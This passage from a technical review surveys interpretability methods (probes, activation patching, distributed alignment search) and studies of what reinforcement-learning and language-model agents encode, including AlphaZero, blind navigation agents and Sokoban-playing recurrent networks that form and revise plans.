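Suppose unit 1 holds a noisy copy of "the partner is going left", unit 2 holds a perfect copy, and the policy reads only unit 1. The best probe puts all its weight on unit 2. Steering along the probe's direction or removing it then has no effect on the agent's behavior, even though the policy uses the concept through unit 1.

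A researcher can instead search for the direction that changes behaviour most when patched. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by adjusting v until the patched network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output does not depend on the first unit, and the second would affect it but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

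Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the true signal. The difference between the two inputs (v·Δ) came from the first unit, and the influence on the output (g·v) came from the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the concept was the order of the names. They patched from sentences with the names reversed and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. In one layer, patching along a direction found by DAS reduced this preference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part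 of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the third unit in the simple example, which carries the true signal, fails the same test, because some combinations of the second and third units also have no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the third unit's effect. They also consider the GPT-2 result a failure to find the concept, because the patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, since several parts of a network may contribute to one decision.

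*Whose Effect Is It?* by Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proposes a more practical check: compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 layer, the rest would have to contribute about −55 percentage points to turn 46.7 into −8. Makelov and colleagues describe such cancellation as an equivalent way to see the problem.

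In tests on language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess came from training the direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible. It largely disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input. So if a learned direction redirects an agent more strongly than replacing its entire memory does, the excess is not further evidence that the agent uses the concept. Ordinary probes are less prone to this problem because they aren't trained to have a large effect on behaviour.

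### Activations that never occurred in training

Patching can produce a combination of activations that the network would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, with one situation at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first situation with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the natural range, although both coordinates came from real situations.

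Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention on language models, and all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect the later layers. But unusual activations may trigger a mechanism that is normally inactive. The network may then behave as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason, or its behaviour may change in situations the researcher didn't test.

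Even patching an agent's whole memory from a real episode doesn't remove the problem, because that memory may not fit what the agent currently sees. The decoys in MemoryDT's first observation were also outside its training data. A researcher can measure how far the edited activations lie from recorded ones, and prefer the smallest edit that has a clear effect. Grant and colleagues trained their DAS interventions with a penalty for unnatural activations, which reduced this distance without making the interventions less accurate. The researchers present this only as an initial solution.

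### Backup pathways

An intervention can also fail because the network has another way to get the same information. It may store the concept in several places. Makelov and colleagues also cite work by McGrath and others, who found that when they disabled one part of a language model, later parts compensated. Those later parts had little effect until then, so an experiment on the intact model would not have revealed them.

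Agents have an additional backup in the environment. If a researcher removes "the target is on the left" from an agent's memory while the target is in view, the agent can recover it from the next image. It is better to make the edit while the target is out of sight, and the researcher may have to repeat it at every step. Removing the concept from several places at once can also reveal a backup, but larger edits do more incidental damage and need to be compared with random edits of the same size.

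## What agents encode about their surroundings and themselves

Researchers have also probed agents far more capable than the small gridworld models described so far. Five studies cover a team video game, chess, navigation without sight, foraging, and a language model that moves through mazes. All five found information about the agent's situation in its activations, but only two tested in any way whether that information affects what the agent does.

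### Facts about a game in progress

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. Each game used a new randomly generated map, and each agent saw only its own first-person view. The best agents had a recurrent memory with a fast part and a slow part. After about 450,000 training games, they won more often than strong human players.

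To find out what the memory contained, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied each to five moments ranging from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They trained a logistic probe for each of the 200 labels on 4.5 million recorded situations, and never split an episode between the training and test data. They measured each probe's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, however rare the "yes" cases are.

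The researchers probed the agents for the concept "both flags are stray", meaning that both lie dropped away from their bases. The AUC was 91% for the best agent and 70% for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself. They also probed an untrained agent as a baseline.

The agent may not have needed memory to encode facts about the flags, because the game displays their status on the screen. The network also received its previous reward as an input, which is unusual, and that reward depended on events such as a teammate picking up the flag. Questions about the recent past, such as whether the agent saw its teammate a moment ago, are a better test of memory, and Jaderberg and colleagues report that the best agent encoded facts about the past particularly well.

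The agents first encoded facts about their own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and their teammate. Their rewards also changed during training. Each agent had its own reward weights for 13 game events, and losing agents copied the weights of better ones, with occasional random changes. Early in training, picking up the flag earned a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The order in which the agents encoded these facts may therefore reflect what they were rewarded for at each stage, as well as what was easy to learn.

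Some facts that were spread over many units of the agent's memory after 45,000 games were encoded in single units by about 200,000 games. One unit was then active only when the agent's teammate had the flag. The researchers called a unit selective if a single threshold on its activity predicted a fact with more than 97% accuracy. Always answering "no" would also pass this test for a fact that is true only 2% of the time, so their plots of the units' activity are better evidence. An obvious experiment would be to mask a unit like the one for the teammate's flag and see whether the agent stops escorting its teammate, but the researchers didn't try it.

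### Chess concepts by layer and training step

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) examines a much larger set of concepts. AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A separate search procedure uses both outputs to look ahead, but the study covers only the network. The network has 20 blocks of layers, with 16,384 activations at the end of each block.

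Many of the labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as king safety and mobility. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own and computed all the labels for positions from 100,000 human games. For numerical concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. Their probes were linear and sparse, which means that training minimised

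average squared error + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where the second term penalises every weight that isn't zero. A larger λ forces the probe to rely on fewer activations.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trained a separate probe for each concept at each block and at many checkpoints, to show where in the network a concept can be decoded and when in training this becomes possible. Every checkpoint received the same positions from human games, so any change in a probe's score between checkpoints had to come from the network. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, R² at the tenth block was very low early in training, began to rise after 16,000 steps and was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards. Many other concepts became easier to decode at around 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. The controls were a probe trained on the network's input and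 a probe trained to predict random numbers.

Probe results differ between layers. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improved throughout the network, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's possible replies. But scores for Stockfish's measures of threats and material imbalance peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. The later blocks may discard this information after using it, or encode it nonlinearly. A researcher who probed only the last block could wrongly conclude that the network had never computed it.

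Being in check became easier to decode over the first few blocks, whereas Hammersborg and Strümke could detect it only weakly in their small-board agent. Both results could be correct, since the two studies used different networks and boards, but the difference shows that it is unsafe to generalise from one chess agent to another.

### What limits the chess results

The penalty on the probes' weights affects some of the scores. Probes could count each player's pieces from any block, and even from the network's input, but they could predict the difference between the two counts only after the network was trained. A linear probe without the penalty could subtract one count from the other, so the information was already available before training. The sparse probe's success on the trained network therefore shows that the network has learned to represent the difference compactly.

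McGrath and colleagues give another example. Suppose the network has one unit for each square, which activates when a queen on that square can be captured. The information is complete but spread over 64 units, so a sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest.

A poor score can also mean that the label is a bad fit. In the 12 test positions where the probe overestimated White's advantage most, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, so its evaluation can ignore one that is about to happen, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account. The researchers also accept that no R² threshold establishes that a concept is present, and that a probe may be detecting something correlated with the concept instead.

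They did not intervene on the network, and they explain why doing so would be hard. Changing the position on the board usually changes several concepts at once. For example, a pinned queen can't move away without exposing its own king to check, so rescuing the queen from capture also changes something else. Editing the activations avoids that problem but risks the unnatural combinations described earlier.

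Researchers tried to predict the chess network's estimate of the result from the concept labels. Material started to matter for this prediction at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. When the prediction used only the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the piece values that chess books teach. This connects the concepts with an output of the network, but not with the activations that the probes used.

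Behaviour also provides some independent evidence. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He thought that the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material, and that the 64,000-step version was better than the 32,000-step version mainly at judging king safety. Those concepts began to predict the network's estimate in the same order. People already had names for all of these concepts, although *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later drew new chess concepts from AlphaZero.

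### Maps in the memory of agents without sight

AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so its network doesn't have to infer where the pieces are. But in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues gave PointNav agents only the goal's coordinates and the agents' own position and heading, so the agents could learn where the walls were only by walking into them.

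The agents reached nearly every goal, but not by short routes. Their efficiency averaged 62.9%, measured as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with zero for a failed episode. That is still much better than the 46% scored by a simple program that walks straight towards the goal and follows any wall it meets, even when the researchers told it which way to turn.

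The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when a step forward changed their position less than it should. A linear probe on their memory detected collisions with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe that used only 10 of the 3,072 units reached 96%.

To look for a map in the agent's memory, the researchers trained a separate neural network to draw, from the agent's final memory, the building's free space within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. They scored each drawn map by dividing the area it shared with the true map by the total area the two maps covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained agent led along the same paths. A score of 32.5% means the drawn map is roughly half right, which is impressive for an agent that cannot see. For example, if both maps cover 100 squares and share 49 of them,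 the score is 49/151, or about 32.5%.

Some of that map may come from the decoder rather than the agent. When an agent followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as if the agent were in a corridor. The decoder could have learned from its training maps that buildings have corridors, and the researchers acknowledge that the agent's memory alone isn't enough to predict places the agent never visited. A decoder that receives a plain record of the agent's path would be a useful further baseline.

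Another network used the agent's memory to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. It made larger errors on detours that looped back on themselves than on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours, and so keeps mainly what is relevant to reaching its goal. That would link the agent's memory to its goal, but a network that guessed a smooth route would also make errors on loops.

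Training also strongly affected what an agent encoded. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised routes, reaching every goal there and none in new buildings. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sight makes the task easy enough to solve without a map. Janny and colleagues did recover the layout around a robot with cameras and depth sensors, but only for the nearest few metres.

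### Giving the memory to a second agent

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the memory is useful for navigation. After an agent reached its goal, they copied its memory into a second agent of the same design, which they had trained to start with a memory of this kind. The second agent then had to get from the same starting point to the same goal, in a building that was new to both agents.

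The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. It took shortcuts and rarely followed walls. But agents that started with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network, also did better than the first agent, so the 13-point gain over these controls is a better estimate of the inherited memory's value than the full 22-point difference. The memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal to the starting point instead, so it wasn't merely a list of moves to repeat.

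The second agent was trained to use the first agent's memory, much as a probe is trained to read labels from activations, so this experiment does not test the same thing as patching. The second agent's success shows that the memory contains enough information to find a better route, but not that the first agent was using that information. Patching the first agent's own memory, without further training, would test whether it was.

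A separate experiment does show that the original agent uses its memory. The researchers let it keep only its most recent observations. With one observation it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until it could keep about 1,000, an average of 89 metres of travel. Agents trained from the start to use 256 observations also did worse than the original, which suggests that the drop wasn't just a result of limiting an agent trained with unlimited memory. So the agent depends on information from long ago, though the experiment doesn't show whether that information is a map.

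### Studying behaviour and activity together

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) began with their agents' behaviour. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 gridworld in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food appears only in scattered patches, which run out as the agent eats and refill slowly. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and when it dies, it starts again in a new arena. It has a recurrent memory and learns through PPO.

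An agent can survive in such an environment in many ways, so a high reward reveals little about what it is doing. The researchers divided long recordings into segments and found that the agent first made loops out from the starting point and back, each in a new direction. It then mostly travelled directly between patches it had already found. The reward did not specifically encourage exploration.

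They then used facts about each patch's history to predict which patch the agent would return to. They did this with a generalised linear model, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed function, as a logistic probe does. The agent preferred patches that it had visited recently and patches that had provided more food. In some runs it also preferred patches where its estimate of its position had been less certain. To choose an out-of-sight patch based on how much food it once provided, the agent needs some kind of memory.

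This evidence about the agent's memory has an advantage over a probe's score because it connects a patch's past yield with the agent's choice. However, past yield may be correlated with something else that attracts the agent, such as how easy the patch is to reach.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly reversed the usual direction of probing by predicting each unit's activity from the agent's location, to see how much of the network encodes position. They also trained a recurrent decoder to reconstruct the agent's earlier path from its memory and to predict its later positions. The decoder's predictions were highly accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they take as a strong indication of planning. Ruling out a simple habit requires the kind of comparison with observations that Bush and colleagues made.

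This agent was trained to output its position relative to the centre of the arena as well as to choose actions, so it is much less surprising that its network encodes position than it would be in an agent trained on reward alone. The researchers report that the extra task considerably changed the agent's behaviour and internal activity, and improved its performance in the largest arenas. They also found that agents without memory could not survive for long. They do not describe editing a trained agent's memory, so it is unclear from their account whether the agent uses the positions that the decoder recovered.

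The two kinds of analysis are more useful together, even without an intervention. Researchers can use the behavioural model to choose which facts to label, such as a patch's past yield. A probe could then show whether the agent's memory holds that fact before the agent sets off. Editing the memory could show whether the agent then chooses a different patch.

### A language model's map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, studies a very different kind of agent, GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained this language model to predict text, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The researchers did not train it to navigate. They gave it written instructions and a grid of text symbols showing the walls, the goal and its own position, and asked for one move at a time. The whole grid was visible,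 so the model did not have to remember or discover anything. They also told it its goal, so finding the goal's location in its activations is not evidence that it learned a goal from reward.

The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model reasoned in words, and again after it finished reasoning. Their probes took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The researchers repeated this for every square to draw the map encoded in the activations.

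On 11-by-11 grids, the linear probe labelled 39.1% of squares correctly and a probe with one hidden layer labelled 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the design of the probe could explain much of the difference. If h is the activations and the square is in column x and row y, the linear probe's score for "goal" is

w·h + ax + by + c

The activations add the same amount, w·h, to the score of every square in the grid, so they cannot make "goal" more likely at one square than at another, even if the model encodes the goal's column and row perfectly in two separate units. To mark the right square, a probe has to compare the goal's coordinates with the square's, and a linear probe can't do that. It would be fairer to train a linear probe to predict the goal's column and row directly, or to train a separate linear probe for each square, as in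 the Othello-GPT studies.

The paper's results for distance support this suspicion. In that test, the probes predicted a single number, the length of the shortest path to the goal, so they did not need to compare coordinates. The linear probe had an R² of 0.42 before the model reasoned and 0.47 afterwards, while the nonlinear probe had 0.40 and 0.36. The nonlinear probe's average errors were smaller by between a quarter and half a step, but this advantage was much smaller than the one it had on the maps.

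The overall accuracy of the maps is also hard to interpret. The outer ring of squares is always wall in the paper's example grids, and makes up 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid. A probe given only the coordinates would get those squares right without using the activations. The results for the agent and the goal are more informative. Across grid sizes, the nonlinear probe found 72–100% of agent squares and 83–99% of goal squares, though it often marked neighbouring squares too. The square it rated most probable was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15-by-15 grids. The probe was worse at locating individual walls.

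After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode. The model may no longer need a detailed map once it has chosen a move.

### Do the decoded maps explain the moves?

An agent that makes a wrong move may be pursuing the right goal with a wrong idea of where things are. To test this, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the moves the model made. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers suggest that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

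The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The true grid predicted about 86.9% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. In those cases the error probably came from the probe, not the model. Since there are only four moves, and two are often equally good, some wrong moves will also match an inaccurate map by chance. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other grids would show how many.

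The researchers got better agreement when they considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. They see this as a sign that the model acts on an imprecise representation of where things are. But every extra position makes it easier for a move to count as correct, so some improvement was inevitable.

They also patched activations between pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both. Patching a single layer never changed the model's chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the points where the probes had read the activations. Patching all the layers at once did change it. In pairs where the best move should have stayed the same, patching left the chosen move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the edits were not simply disrupting the model.

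The single-layer patches may have failed because the information is spread over many layers, as the researchers think, or because the model can still get it from the original text of the grid, which a small recurrent network can't do. The success of the larger patches adds little, because replacing the activations for the grid in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. Neither result shows that the model uses the particular map that the probes decoded.

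### Comparing the studies

The scores below use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. Where the test of use is blank, the researchers described no experiment on whether the agent relies on the information.

| Study and agent | Labels | Probe | Example result | Comparisons | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues, capture the flag | 200 yes-or-no facts about the game | Linear | 91% AUC for "both flags are stray" | Untrained agent, simpler trained agent | |
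| McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero | Stockfish's scores and 116 other chess concepts | Linear, sparse | R² above 0.75 for Stockfish's evaluation | Network input, random labels, early checkpoints | |
| Wijmans and colleagues, blind navigation | Collisions, free space, past positions | Linear for collisions, neural networks for the rest | 98% accuracy for collisions, 32.5% overlap for maps | Guessing for collisions, untrained agent for maps | Shortened memory; memory given to a second agent |
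| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, ForageWorld | Past, present and future position | Linear model of each unit, recurrent decoder | Position decodable 50–100 steps ahead | Different arenas and stages of training | |
| Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Agent, goal, walls, open space | Linear and one hidden layer | 39.1% and 75.7% of squares correct | Different probes, layers and grid sizes | Patching, effective only across all layers |

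Agents encoded their own location, or the location of something relative to them, in every study except the chess one, and iSEE's agents also encoded their progress from the starting point. This is often the least surprising finding, because the blind agents received their position at every step, the foraging agent had to report it, and GPT-OSS-20B could read it in the prompt. It is more impressive when an agent encodes something it had to work out, such as a collision it had no sensor for or a checkmate threat that appears several layers into a network.

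Linear probes were enough to decode most individual facts about the current situation. The researchers used nonlinear probes mainly for whole maps and past routes. Only Arghal and colleagues directly compared the two kinds on a map, and their linear probe could not have succeeded, so none of these studies establishes that an agent encodes its surroundings in a form that only a nonlinear probe can decode.

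Some of the missing experiments would be easier than others. Masking the unit for "my teammate has the flag", or the ten units that reveal a collision, would need only the trained agent and a random control. Editing a map decoded by a neural network would be harder, because such a decoder doesn't provide a single direction along which to change the agent's memory.

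## What agents encode about future actions and outcomes

Labels about the future, such as the route the agent will take or how well the episode will turn out, are more relevant to the agent's goal than labels about the present. For example, two CoinRun agents might both encode the positions of the coin and the end wall, and differ only in whether the route they encode leads to the coin or the wall.

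But habit can also make an agent's future actions predictable, so a probe has to predict them better than one that receives only the observation. The evidence for a plan is stronger if the decoded future also changes when a route is blocked, improves when the agent has more time to compute, and can be edited to change what the agent does many steps later. Researchers have looked for all three signs in agents that play Sokoban.

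### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A standard Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In a typical version, the agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for completing the level.

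The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the agent has no built-in component for predicting how the environment will respond to an action. The version in these studies runs through its three layers of grid-shaped memory three times for every move, and each run is called a tick. Information passes between neighbouring squares in each tick, so it can travel several squares across the board before the agent acts.

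DRC agents rival programs with built-in planning at Sokoban, and they solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before their first move. These results suggest planning, though a large collection of learned rules might also produce them. Bush and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

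### Reading the plan from the agent's memory

Besides the box-push labels described earlier, each square has a label for the direction of the agent's next move onto it, or "never" if the agent doesn't move onto it again. Both kinds of label change during the episode. For example, once the agent has crossed a square, the move label refers to the agent's next visit.

Like the box-push probes, probes for the agent's own moves far outperformed probes that received only the observation. Because the scores varied little between the three layers, Bush and colleagues suggested that each layer refines a plan it receives from the one before.

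The decoded directions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. The probe's training did not encourage this, because the probe predicts each square separately. Some paths had flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle.

Drawing the arrows after each tick shows how a plan develops. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. In one level, the first path led a box along an attractive but blocked route, and the agent replaced it with a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target it planned to push a box to. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, but the examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such revisions happen.

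The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. The board did not change while the agent stood still, so the improvement must have come from computation inside the network. This is evidence against a simple reflex, but it doesn't show that the agent was comparing alternatives, since the predictions would also improve if information merely needed time to spread from one part of the board to another.

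The researchers also compared copies of the agent saved after every million steps of early training. Copies whose plans were easier to decode gained more from the extra time. This is consistent with the agent using its plans, although easier decoding and larger gains could both be signs of a better-trained agent.

### Making the agent carry out a different plan

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. They made 25 levels of each type and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection. Without interference, the agent took the short route.

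They steered the agent by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent made that first move. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

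| Layer edited | Walking route, probe's vectors | Walking route, random | Box route, probe's vectors | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In the published examples, the decoded plan switched to the long route within a few steps. This switch is much stronger evidence of planning than a change in the next action would be.

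The random controls did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely. For walking routes, the standard deviation across the five random sets was between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. The gap between the probe's vectors and the random ones is convincing for walking routes and for box routes in the third layer, but less convincing for box routes in the first layer.

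### Harder levels and a more precise edit

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by Taufeeque and others, reports similar experiments on a DRC agent with the same design. The two groups worked at the same time, but not wholly independently. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both papers, and Taufeeque's group adapted some of its labels from Bush and colleagues.

Its probes read all three layers at once and predicted future moves on levels from a standard "hard" set. The box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For editing, the researchers made the smallest change that raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level, and they set its scores for the other directions to zero, rather than adding a fixed vector. They report that they needed this precision to get an effect on hard levels.

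They then measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The "best case" column counts a success if at least one of the alternative actions worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
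| Next target to receive a box | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average is lower than the best case partly because the agent tended not to follow edits that would have trapped a box. The edited square was apparently only one influence on its choice. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead, as expected of an agent that steers towards a completed level rather than playing out a stored sequence. The researchers offer an explanation for both observations that gives the agent less credit. They edited only one square, so the rest of the memory still contradicted the edit.

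The label in the last row, "the target that will receive the next box", is the closest of the four to an immediate goal, but it was the hardest to decode, and editing it had the least effect. The agent may not record its next target separately, because the path already leads there.

The two papers' results on the agent's own moves appear to conflict, but the tests were different. Edits to these moves were the most successful in Bush and colleagues' levels and had little effect in the other study. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits throughout an episode, on several squares, in levels where the agent had to walk far to reach any box. The other study tested single steps in crowded levels, where the agent's movements mostly follow from the boxes it has to push.

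### Pacing

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* calls this "pacing" and argues that it gives the network time to finish its plan.

The evidence for this is good. At the start of a loop, the box-direction probe's F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.68 at the same time step in other episodes, so the agent paced when its plan was poor. During loops, the plan improved about 60% faster per step than outside them. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of an episode removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained agents with a "wait" action that carried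 a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents waited instead of walking in loops.

Extra time helps the agent avoid greedy mistakes. On levels that it solved only after six waiting steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Pacing gives up a little reward to make a much larger reward more likely. An agent that valued completing the level would do this, but training favours the trade-off whether or not the agent represents it. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop scored an F1 of only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering "yes". The agent may just be less likely to push a box while its plan is weak.

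### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the network's weights. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. For example, one path channel, which can be read without a probe, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

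They checked the classification by erasing what channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. Some path channels hold moves due soon and others hold moves due much later, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions.

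The weights between path channels extend a path one square at a time. Suppose a box is on square 2 of a corridor and a target is on square 6. The table shows an invented, simplified version of the channel for pushing right, where + means the agent will push a box right from that square and − means it won't.

| Situation | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor, at first | + | 0 | 0 | + |
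| Open corridor, after extension | + | + | + | + |
| Wall on square 4, at first | + | 0 | − | + |
| Wall on square 4, after one extension | + | − | − | − |
| Wall on square 4, after another | − | − | − | − |

In the open corridor, one part of the path grows forward from the box and the other grows backward from the target until they meet. If there is a wall, the same weights spread its negative value along the path until the path is erased. A path in another direction can then replace it at the box's square. When two paths compete there, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. In a level built with two equally good paths, both stayed active after the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other.

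They also used their account to make the agent solve a larger level. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls), but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped it keep longer paths intact and solve a 40-by-40 level. Few explanations of a trained network have passed such a demanding test. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

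Taufeeque and colleagues compared editing the channels with the earlier probe-based edits, again counting an edit as successful if any alternative action worked. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, little more than the 82.5% for probe-based edits. For the agent's own moves, editing the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. The researchers explain that the probes had also given weight to channels merely correlated with the plan. They add that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which helps explain why Bush and colleagues' walking edits worked so well.

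### Is this search, and for what?

Both groups agree that the DRC agent stores a plan, that the plan improves with more computation, and that it guides behaviour, but they disagree about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues thought its planning strongly resembled a search from both ends at once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The paper concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense, because it had found neither simultaneous plans nor any comparison of their values.

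The later study did find simultaneous plans and a mechanism that selects between them. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the agent a mesa-optimiser, with the strength of its path channels serving as a learned value function. That claim is more debatable, because the training reward penalises every step but a path's strength doesn't fall with its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. So the network has a procedure that usually selects good plans, which is not quite the same as scoring outcomes against a represented objective.

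In this account, the goal enters the planning process through the weights that read the image, which start backward paths at the targets. "Boxes on targets" is therefore built into the planning procedure and does not appear to be stored as a separate fact that a researcher could replace. The experiments don't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, because in ordinary levels pushing boxes onto targets is exactly what the reward is for.

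Planning may not depend on this design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of *Pac-Man*, and in a Sokoban agent without recurrent memory. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

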